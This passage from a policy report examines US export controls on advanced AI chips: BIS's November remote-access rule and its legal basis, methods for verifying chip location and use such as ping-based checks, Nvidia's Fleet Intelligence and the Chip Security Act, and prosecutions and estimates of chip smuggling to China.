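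BIS can add more countries. According to Stan, it has also warned that if governments tolerate evasion, it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or listings. Holland & Knight mention a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only approved companies. Other law firms name only the five countries in their summaries, probably because the Emirates belong to a group of countries that needed licences before.

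The rule's third target is chips that Chinese companies design and foreign foundries make. In January 2025 BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required foundries and packaging companies to presume that the most advanced logic chips were controlled data-centre chips. A foundry could overcome the presumption if BIS trusted the designer, or if a foundry or approved packager attested that the finished chip was below certain limits.

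The November rule removes two of these routes for designers from China, the five newly controlled countries and several other groups of countries. Foundries now generally need either a designer that BIS recognises or a licence. The change also affects some friendly countries. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips, who can't qualify as "authorized" and need individual approval from BIS.

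### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The same document formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule had remained in the regulations for 18 months although BIS said it would not enforce it, so companies were unsure which parts still applied. The repeal removes the three tiers of countries, the exceptions for small orders and trusted companies, and a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed AI models.

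BIS kept its claim to jurisdiction over chips made in Taiwan with American technology, wherever they are in the world and even after a company builds them into a foreign server. Without that claim, BIS could hardly regulate a data centre in Japan.

The new approach sets no national ceiling for most countries. It restricts what data centres do for Chinese customers and singles out a few countries where BIS thinks chips go missing. India would have had a ceiling equivalent to 50,000 H100s under the Diffusion Rule, but now a company there can import more than that if it doesn't serve restricted customers. But the new rule is stricter for a small data centre with Chinese clients, because its threshold is less than half the annual amount allowed under the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders.

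### May BIS regulate a service?

BIS licenses exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip sends none of these to the customer, who submits data and gets back results. BIS took this view in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Cloud companies around the world relied on that position.

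Critics can also point to BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act. If BIS already had power over the renting of computing capacity, it's hard to see why it asked Congress for a law. The law firm WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS can legally impose every part of the rule.

The best argument for BIS is that the rule mostly regulates hardware. The seller needs a licence because it knows what its chips will be used for, and export controls have worked this way for decades. A machine tool that can be sold to a furniture factory without a licence may need one if the buyer will use it to make missiles. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. The regulations also count a change in an item's end use as a transfer within a country,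 which gives BIS some basis for controlling chips after delivery. An agency can also ask Congress for clearer powers without conceding that it has none.

This argument is strong for new shipments and fairly good for changes of use, but much weaker for existing services. If a data centre rented 2,000 chips to Tencent before the rule and continues to do so, nobody has exported anything and the use has not changed. WilmerHale point out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these operators would violate by continuing. BIS might answer that it can refuse them future chips anyway, which is probably why the rule includes that threat.

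A court may never settle the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the procedural law that companies normally use to challenge American regulations, so a challenger would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its authority under the act. The companies with the most reason to sue also need BIS to approve their next chips.

### Were past rentals unlawful?

BIS also claims that some rentals were already illegal before November. Since 2023 the regulations have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In the new rule's introduction, BIS says this requirement always covered exports on behalf of a Chinese company that used more than half of a data centre's capacity remotely. It tells companies that broke it to report themselves.

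Different data centres fail the old and new tests. A data centre with 1,000 H200s that rents 600 to a Chinese company fails the old test, because 600 is more than half of its chips, but stays below the new threshold at 9.5 million TPP. One with 20,000 H200s that rents 2,000 to Chinese companies passes the old test but exceeds the new threshold.

If a Chinese company asks an operator to build a data centre in Malaysia and then rents all of it, BIS could reasonably argue from the words "for an entity" that the operator imported the chips for that company. BIS made a similar argument about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in May 2026, when a spokesperson told reporters that its new guidance only clarified requirements in force since 2023, according to Quartz (2026).

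But BIS didn't clearly say in 2023 that renting counted, and in older opinions it had said that renting didn't. Wiley write that before the new rule, American export controls did not stop data centres from providing remote access. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney say, a little more cautiously, that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" it, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. National Law Review's commentary mocks BIS's claim that the ban had existed all along.

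Nvidia told data-centre operators in early November that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The requirement resembles BIS's 50% test, but it came only weeks before the rule, so it is little evidence of what companies understood in 2023.

The critics seem to have the better argument about punishment, because American courts generally don't let an agency penalise a company for breaking a requirement it could not reasonably have known about, and BIS's published position suggested there was no such requirement. BIS's reading could still influence companies without any prosecutions. An operator that wants new licences may report itself, which would give BIS a detailed account of its Chinese customers.

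### First reactions

Chinese companies reportedly began looking for foreign capacity before the rule appeared. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a Reuters report of 12 November, based on three unnamed sources. It says that some companies had contacted data centres about reserving space, and that one large Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so. They reportedly feared that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive would help the Remote Access Security Act through Congress. Neither the scandal nor the Reuters report has been confirmed here, and the article may be fiction.

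These companies probably gained little by reserving capacity early. BIS gave existing services 90 days and no permanent protection, so a contract that puts the data centre over the threshold needs a licence by February, whether it was signed on 12 November or in 2024.

After the rule came out, Asian data centres that had planned to rent computing time to Chinese companies were trying to sell it to American buyers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The article's source is Ronit Jain, whose startup, Liquid Compute, is building an exchange for computing capacity. On his index, the price of an hour on a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November.

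This suggests Chinese tenants cancelled leases or didn't sign ones that operators expected, but Jain named no companies. He also said the price was already falling in October, so the rule can't explain the whole decline. Even after the fall, a B300 cost over 50% more than a year earlier. Operators seem to be finding other users for the chips fairly easily, which fits the general shortage.

For the same reason, the rule may cost Nvidia less than some analysts expect. The Vanguard USA reports that Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, replied that Nvidia's backlog of orders was so large that its total revenue would not change. If she is right, the rule mainly moves chips from one group of customers to another.

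Chinese reactions were less relaxed. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures without saying what they would be.

The foundry changes should have stopped some shipments at once, since a foundry now needs a licence to ship an advanced chip unless the chip's designer is recognised. There is little public evidence of this so far. Foundries rarely discuss individual customers, and the affected designers have little reason to disclose that they can't get their chips.

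On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping H200s or other licensed Hopper chips to China. The new rule did not require this, because it restricts data centres outside China and the H200 sales had their own licences under the January policy. Nvidia also created a board committee on national security and export compliance that day, so it may have wanted to show restraint while politicians were angry with it. Beijing was letting in few H200s anyway, so Nvidia gave up little by stopping.

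Kress did not indicate whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia's board has since reinstated Huang, the strongest advocate of selling to China, 11 days after he resigned. If BIS has left the licences in place, Nvidia could resume shipping without applying for new ones.

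## How governments track chips and their use

Most of the conditions that BIS attaches to AI chips depend on where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. BIS can't observe these facts from Washington, and each requires separate evidence. For example, an H200 that Alibaba bought under licence could be in the right building in Hangzhou while a military laboratory uses it over a network.

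*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) separates the same three questions and describes methods that could be in use within about a year. These methods mostly detect possible violations, which officials still have to investigate and prove.

### Customs records, registers and inspections

Governments can start looking for missing chips in the customs records they already collect. These give the type, value, origin and destination of each shipment, and two countries' records of the same trade should roughly match. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but the two countries may also classify some goods differently. Investigators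 can use such records to choose which trade routes to examine, but they can't identify the missing chips from them, because a customs code for servers doesn't show which chips are inside.

A register gives each chip a unique number and records its owner and site. It shows only where a chip should be, so it becomes useful when somebody finds the chip elsewhere. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia a year earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. That identified the buyer but not how the servers reached Shanghai. BIS will get some of the data for a register from the monthly reports that its November rule requires. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think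 tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a broader duty to notify the government about AI chips.

Export officers can also visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the register, using a random sample instead of checking every chip. If 10% of a site's chips are missing, a random sample of 30 numbers from the register will include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 1% are missing, officers need to check about 300 to be equally confident. A visit gives strong evidence only about the day it takes place.

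Visits are also expensive, and Avellar recommends keeping them for high-risk exports. A video walk-through directed by an auditor costs less, but the operator could stage it or use AI to fake the footage. American officials have reportedly hidden trackers in some chip shipments, according to The Tech Portal.

### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite positioning works badly for locating AI chips because the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and a dishonest operator can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Most proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a message, a method called ping-based verification.

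Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server in nearby Singapore sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer installed, and sends it back. The server checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip, and measures how long the round trip took.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so:

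maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Radio signals travel up to 50% faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious regulator might allow 1,500 km. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be in Hong Kong under either assumption.

The response time gives only a maximum distance to the chip. Cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than that limit. An operator can also make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, so a long response time proves very little. But the operator can't make the signal travel faster, so a short response time can show that the chip isn't in China.

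| Round trip from Singapore | Farthest the chip can be | What a regulator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | It is in Singapore, Johor or the nearest part of Indonesia |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | It is in the region and not in China |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | It may be in Johor on a slow connection, or in China |

Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. But the method can't reliably distinguish places that are close together. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are about 30 km apart, which adds only 0.3 milliseconds to a round trip, so the Chinese government couldn't use it to check that a company's H200s had stayed in Hong Kong.

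The method also needs the chip to be switched on and connected, so it can't follow chips through shipping and storage. Some lawful data centres stay offline for security and would need inspections instead. Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small hardware differences rather than a stored key. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

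The servers would be cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 37 H200s. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found the method more cost-effective than physical inspections. CSET recommends combining location checks with a small number of inspections, according to a summary on its *export controls* page. That seems right, since inspectors could focus on chips that stop responding or respond unusually slowly.

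### Nvidia's location software

Developers have demonstrated the delay method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to protect its AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, which cites Reuters. This suggests the method works at scale, although Alphabet, unlike a smuggler, has no reason to deceive the system.

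In December 2025 Nvidia was developing optional location software to help customers monitor their chips, starting with its Blackwell generation, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, just before Congress questioned it about diverted chips, Nvidia made the tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for AI cloud providers outside the United States. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that the requirement covers all such providers that rent out Nvidia's chips, but CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers "some" of them. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery.

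The software runs on more than 100,000 chips. Even if these were all Nvidia's best chips, they would make up only about 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese report that draws on The Register, the software collects a chip's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay. The chip signs these data, and the software sends them to an Nvidia server for checking. But Korea JoongAng Daily quotes TechCrunch as reporting that Fleet Intelligence doesn't provide data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled stock by itself. It is unclear how much Nvidia would see, though the two accounts may describe different parts of the system.

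Smugglers presumably won't install the software, so Nvidia could detect their chips only by checking which of the chips it sold to each customer aren't reporting. It would also have to be willing to act on the result, even though it profits from selling to those customers.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to keep the Act in the final bill. The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every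 year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows some choice of method, listing regular site audits, certifications by American companies that control the chips, and ping-based verification. A later draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the department a year from enactment to impose the requirement, though the final bill could set a different deadline.

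A signed reply from a chip in Johor is much stronger evidence than a certificate, because the operator can't easily fake the reply, whereas a certificate is only a company's statement about its own stock. If the department accepts certificates widely, the Act may add little to what exporters already promise.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, because the company would be unlikely to make customers use a tool it thought couldn't work.

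The Act would not let anyone switch off a chip that turns up in China. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

### Who is using the chips

Know-your-customer checks start with documents. According to a commentary from Fudan University, BIS guidance asks exporters to confirm that a customer was in business before October 2022 and to check where its money comes from and who ultimately owns it. The date helps expose shell companies set up to evade the first broad American controls on AI chips, which began that month.

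Investigators can also trace owners through company registers and filings. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, used trade and corporate records to map the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips. The method relies on a public trail, so it fails when owners use someone else's name. Avellar notes that enhanced checks are useful before a sale but not for continuous monitoring. A buyer can pass every check and then rent its chips to someone else.

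Cloud companies have better data on the people who rent chips, because they record which chips each account uses and for how long. An official can use the bill to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. For example, 1,000 H100s rented for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations at the H100's peak 16-bit rate. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, roughly four times as many.

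But this total covers only one account at one company. A customer can use several providers, and an account holder can resell computing time. BIS's November rule requires suppliers to look for Chinese customers and owners, but what they find will depend on what data centres know and are willing to share.

### What the chips are doing

The simplest way to check a declared use is to ask whether it makes sense for the customer. Avellar suggests comparing the declaration with public records of the customer's business. If a textile wholesaler orders 2,000 AI chips, the exporter should ask why. This check can catch a careless lie, but a real AI company could still break its promises about military use.

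Electricity meters can help estimate the maximum number of chips running at a site, but not whether those chips are training a language model or simulating the climate. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 possible mechanisms, Ansari (2026) found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Small projects are also easy to miss. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would be hard to notice at a 100-megawatt site.

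Cloud companies could combine data on power use, network traffic and memory use to identify AI training. Ansari cites software that did so with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Even at that accuracy, most alerts could be false if training runs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software were wrong 5% of the time about each kind of job, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five in six alerts would be false. Researchers have not systematically tested how well the software works against customers who disguise their jobs.

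Malaysia reportedly plans to disclose chip imports and power use, and comparing the two could help officials detect missing chips. For example, 100,000 imported H200s would need about 125 megawatts when busy, before cooling. If the data centres that bought them drew only 50 megawatts, officials would have reason to check where the rest were. This wouldn't prove smuggling, because the chips might still be in boxes or running at low power. National totals would hide these mismatches, so the plan's value depends on whether Malaysia publishes, or at least collects, figures for each site.

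### What is ready and what needs years

Ansari rates each mechanism by readiness. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, while those that require research have no working prototype. The table groups the relevant mechanisms by the question they help answer.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Where is the chip? | Who is using it? | What is it doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Trade data, inspections | Cloud billing records | Rough power monitoring, workload detection with cooperative providers |
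| Near-term | Delay software, chip registers | Know-your-customer checks across providers | Workload detection that resists evasion |
| Requires research | Tamper-resistant location hardware | | Built-in meters, proofs of how a model was trained |
| Speculative | | | Training runs that start only when several parties approve |

Delay software probably belongs in the top row because of Nvidia's new requirement, at least for operators who cooperate. The ratings are also one researcher's interpretation of published work, and Ansari generally took the more cautious view when sources disagreed.

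A built-in meter would count the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has performance counters, but they are meant for finding faults and aren't designed to stop an owner from changing the total. In a more ambitious proposal, thousands of small circuits on each chip would check for a valid licence and stop the chip when the licence expired. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Protecting them from an owner with years of physical access would be harder.

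Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such functions, and that wide deployment would take another four years. If work began now, deployment would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034. Deployment could be faster while the stock of chips is growing quickly. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and every new chip has the function, older chips would make up 16% of the stock after two years.

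### Backdoors, privacy and buyers' trust

In July 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. American proposals had given the regulator an obvious reason to ask. Congress had been considering the Chip Security Act since May, and the White House's AI Action Plan called in July for exploring location features on AI chips. Nvidia denied the allegation and said its chips had no kill switches or spyware either.

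The regulator doesn't appear to have published evidence of a backdoor, and a proposal for future chips doesn't show that a chip already on sale has one. The dispute also conflated location checks, which reveal roughly where a chip is, with kill switches, which let an outsider disable it. The Act explicitly does not require a kill switch or geofencing (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area), according to *The Chip Security Act* from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act. Still, a Chinese buyer can't easily inspect everything a chip does, and Foster's proposed licence check could stop a chip from running, so Beijing could reasonably worry about later chips even if the H20 was harmless.

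Some American critics worry about security, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features could give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. The risk is real, because any new software can contain mistakes. It is probably smaller for a simple ping, which can use identity functions that modern chips already have, than for a meter or an off-switch. Inspections would avoid most of the risk but would cost more.

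Customers' privacy depends on how much tracking data leaves the data center. A regulator can check a chip's location using only its identity and the time it takes to respond to a signal. Fleet Intelligence reportedly also collects power and configuration data, which could reveal how heavily a customer uses its chips and perhaps for what kind of work. Governments could limit this exposure by requiring operators to send only location data and letting inspectors see the rest on site.

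The most serious objection for Washington is that foreign customers may buy non-American chips instead. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts, and he expects the same to happen with AI chips. Supporters answer that BIS could approve more exports if it knew where chips were, and they agree with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund that the alternative is broad restrictions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that honest owners could use location reports to show that they had not passed on their chips.

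The satellite comparison is less worrying while chips are scarce, because a data centre in Malaysia has few alternatives to Nvidia. It will matter more if Huawei can export chips in large numbers. A Malaysian operator might accept a location check in return for faster licences, but a check that only adds to the existing restrictions would give it a reason to look for another supplier.

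## Penalties, smuggling and the capacity to enforce

Location checks and customs records can provide evidence that chips have gone missing, but penalties depend on enforcement agencies. In the United States, BIS investigates breaches of export law and imposes civil penalties, while the Department of Justice prosecutes crimes.

### From a lead to a penalty

A case can begin with a tip, an odd shipping record or a company reporting its own mistake. BIS agents ask the seller for documents, and may inspect the buyer's site if the host government agrees. Meanwhile, BIS can hold further shipments, and officers can seize chips that haven't yet left the country. Prosecutions come much later. BIS stopped the server maker Super Micro's shipments to one customer long before the allegations became public, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

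BIS can win a civil case without proving that the company meant to break the law. The maximum penalty for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation (about $374,000 in 2025), or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, twice the value of the $126 million in chip-manufacturing equipment it had illegally shipped to China.

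In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully. Conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, while conspiring to smuggle goods out of the country carries up to 10 years.

BIS can also deny a company export privileges, which forbids others to supply it with goods covered by American export rules. It can do this for 180 days at a time while a case is open. In April 2018 it issued a denial order against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had broken an earlier settlement. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. It agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to have the order lifted.

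### A small agency

Congress raised BIS's budget from about $191 million in fiscal year 2025 to about $235 million for 2026. The Applied Materials penalty was larger than the 2026 budget, but fines go to the Treasury and BIS can't spend them. The agency's 500 to 600 staff enforce export controls, write the rules and process licences for every controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

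The US Bureau of Industry and Security had only about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2025. One of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, including Singapore and Malaysia, two of the largest importers of American AI chips. The bureau's larger budget could pay for more officers, but they would still need the host government's permission to inspect a site.

### Prosecutions since 2025

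The clearest result so far is a guilty plea in Texas. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In October 2025, both pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities, and the owner faced up to ten years in prison. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash across the wider investigation. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 of the chips as having reached China.

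In the largest case, which is still undecided, prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder and two others in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors trace $510 million of them to China in the indictment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Epoch AI points out that other passages in the indictment suggest prosecutors think most of the servers went there. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says it is cooperating.

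A third case began on 1 October 2026, when federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) lists three counts, including conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, over servers worth more than $300 million. There is no verdict yet on these allegations.

Prison sentences can be much shorter than the maximum. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

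In November the Commerce and Justice Departments said they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Commerce also claimed that penalties in export cases had risen 18-fold since the Biden administration. That is hard to believe if it refers to total fines, because BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, and 18 times that alone would be $5.4 billion. Commerce may have been comparing something narrower.

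### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald (2026) says in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the company bought the chips to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Whether such renting was lawful at the time is disputed, but moving the chips to China without a licence would clearly have been illegal.

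Megaspeed is suspected of diverting chips to China partly because Nvidia, when it inspected the company's sites, found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips, some 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. The rest may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage, in transit or at sites that the inspectors didn't visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

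Megaspeed denies diverting chips and says it complies with the law. In November 2026 it announced an internal investigation, according to LB.ua's *США проводять розслідування щодо сінгапурської компанії Megaspeed через чипи для Китаю* (2026), which cites the BBC.

American officials have moved slowly, at least in public. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. As of early December 2026, neither department had announced charges, and The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* notes that such investigations can end without charges.

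The "no sell" list may not have stopped supply. According to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given it permission. If both accounts are right, the department let a company it was investigating keep buying chips. That can be justified, for example to avoid alerting a suspect, but it could also have let many more chips disappear.

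Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed the Commerce Department for weak oversight, and the Senate Banking Committee has called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify in December.

### How many chips reached China

Researchers have to estimate the total value of smuggled chips from the small part that is discovered. C4ADS found documents for 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million together, and the true total is almost certainly far higher.

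One method is to survey the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for servers averaged around 1,200 chips and those for cards 400, which implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and two sellers may list the same chips. CNAS combined this kind of evidence with press reports to estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000.

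Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate averages the results of two methods. The first starts with publicly alleged diversions, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling to reach a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the likely sales of each, and gives about 700,000.

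The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged diversions in Epoch AI's list, and no court has ruled on either. The estimate based on vendor numbers doesn't depend on those cases, so its agreement with the case-based estimate is some reassurance. Agreement with other researchers is weaker evidence, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its vendor model from CNAS, and a ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 also started from CNAS's figure.

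Trade data provide a more independent check. Juniewicz estimated in September 2026, from the gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records, that about $3 billion of chips could have reached China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. If their value per H100-equivalent matched that in Epoch AI's two largest cases, they would amount to roughly 170,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

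The most recent and highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which in November 2026 put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware converts this to between 1.5 million and 2.1 million chips by dividing by the power of the chips alone. If the gigawatts include the rest of each server, at about 1.25 kilowatts per H200, the total would be nearer 1.2 million H200s. SemiAnalysis's figure may also include chips smuggled in 2026, which Epoch AI's estimate excludes, so both could be right. But Epoch AI has published its calculation and SemiAnalysis hasn't, which is a good reason to give Epoch AI's range more weight for the period it covers.

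### Does smuggling pay?

A smuggler who cares only about money will be deterred if:

chance of being caught × loss if caught > resale gain

In one deal on Epoch AI's list, about 2,000 chips that cost roughly $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million, a gain of about $53 million before transport and other costs.

Epoch AI guesses that about 25% of diverted compute is detected, with a range of 10 to 80%. If BIS could fine the smuggler twice the sale price, or $206 million, a 25% chance of being fined would make the expected fine $52 million, almost exactly equal to the gain from smuggling. At a 10% chance, the expected fine would be $21 million. The real chance of a fine must be lower than Epoch AI's detection rate, because that rate includes cases that journalists found but nobody punished.

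The government also has to be able to collect the fine. The table compares a shell company that has $20 million with an established cloud company that expects to earn $100 million a year for five years from new American chips. The last two figures are invented.

| Smuggler and punishment | Chance of being caught | Loss if caught | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell company, $206 million fine | 25% | $20 million | $5 million |
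| Shell company, $412 million fine | 25% | $20 million | $5 million |
| Cloud company, $206 million fine | 25% | $206 million | $52 million |
| Cloud company, same fine and no new chips | 25% | $706 million | $177 million |
| Cloud company, same fine and no new chips | 10% | $706 million | $71 million |

Doubling the fine doesn't deter the shell company, because it can't pay the original fine. The threat of losing future supply deters the cloud company even when the chance of being caught is only 10%.

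To stop the shell company, officers have to seize the chips before it sells them. If they seize half of its shipments, the company pays $100 million for two shipments and sells one for $103 million, so it barely breaks even. That is a very high seizure rate for an agency with a dozen officers abroad. The threat of prison can also deter the people behind a shell company, but only if police in the United States or a friendly country can arrest them.

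Better detection also helps because one discovery can lead investigators back through the records to earlier deals. If each deal has an independent 25% chance of being caught, a smuggler who makes four has a 68% chance of being caught at least once. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed paying whistleblowers a share of the fines they help BIS collect. That could be a cheap way to raise the detection rate, since employees often know things that an inspector would take months to find.

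### Sellers, operators and governments

American chip sellers are the easiest to punish, because they have assets in the United States and need BIS to approve their exports, but it is hard to show what they knew. Nvidia says it has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Jensen Huang of "wilful blindness" after hearing him testify in private on 1 December. Prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness and have sent it subpoenas about Super Micro's products and about Megaspeed.

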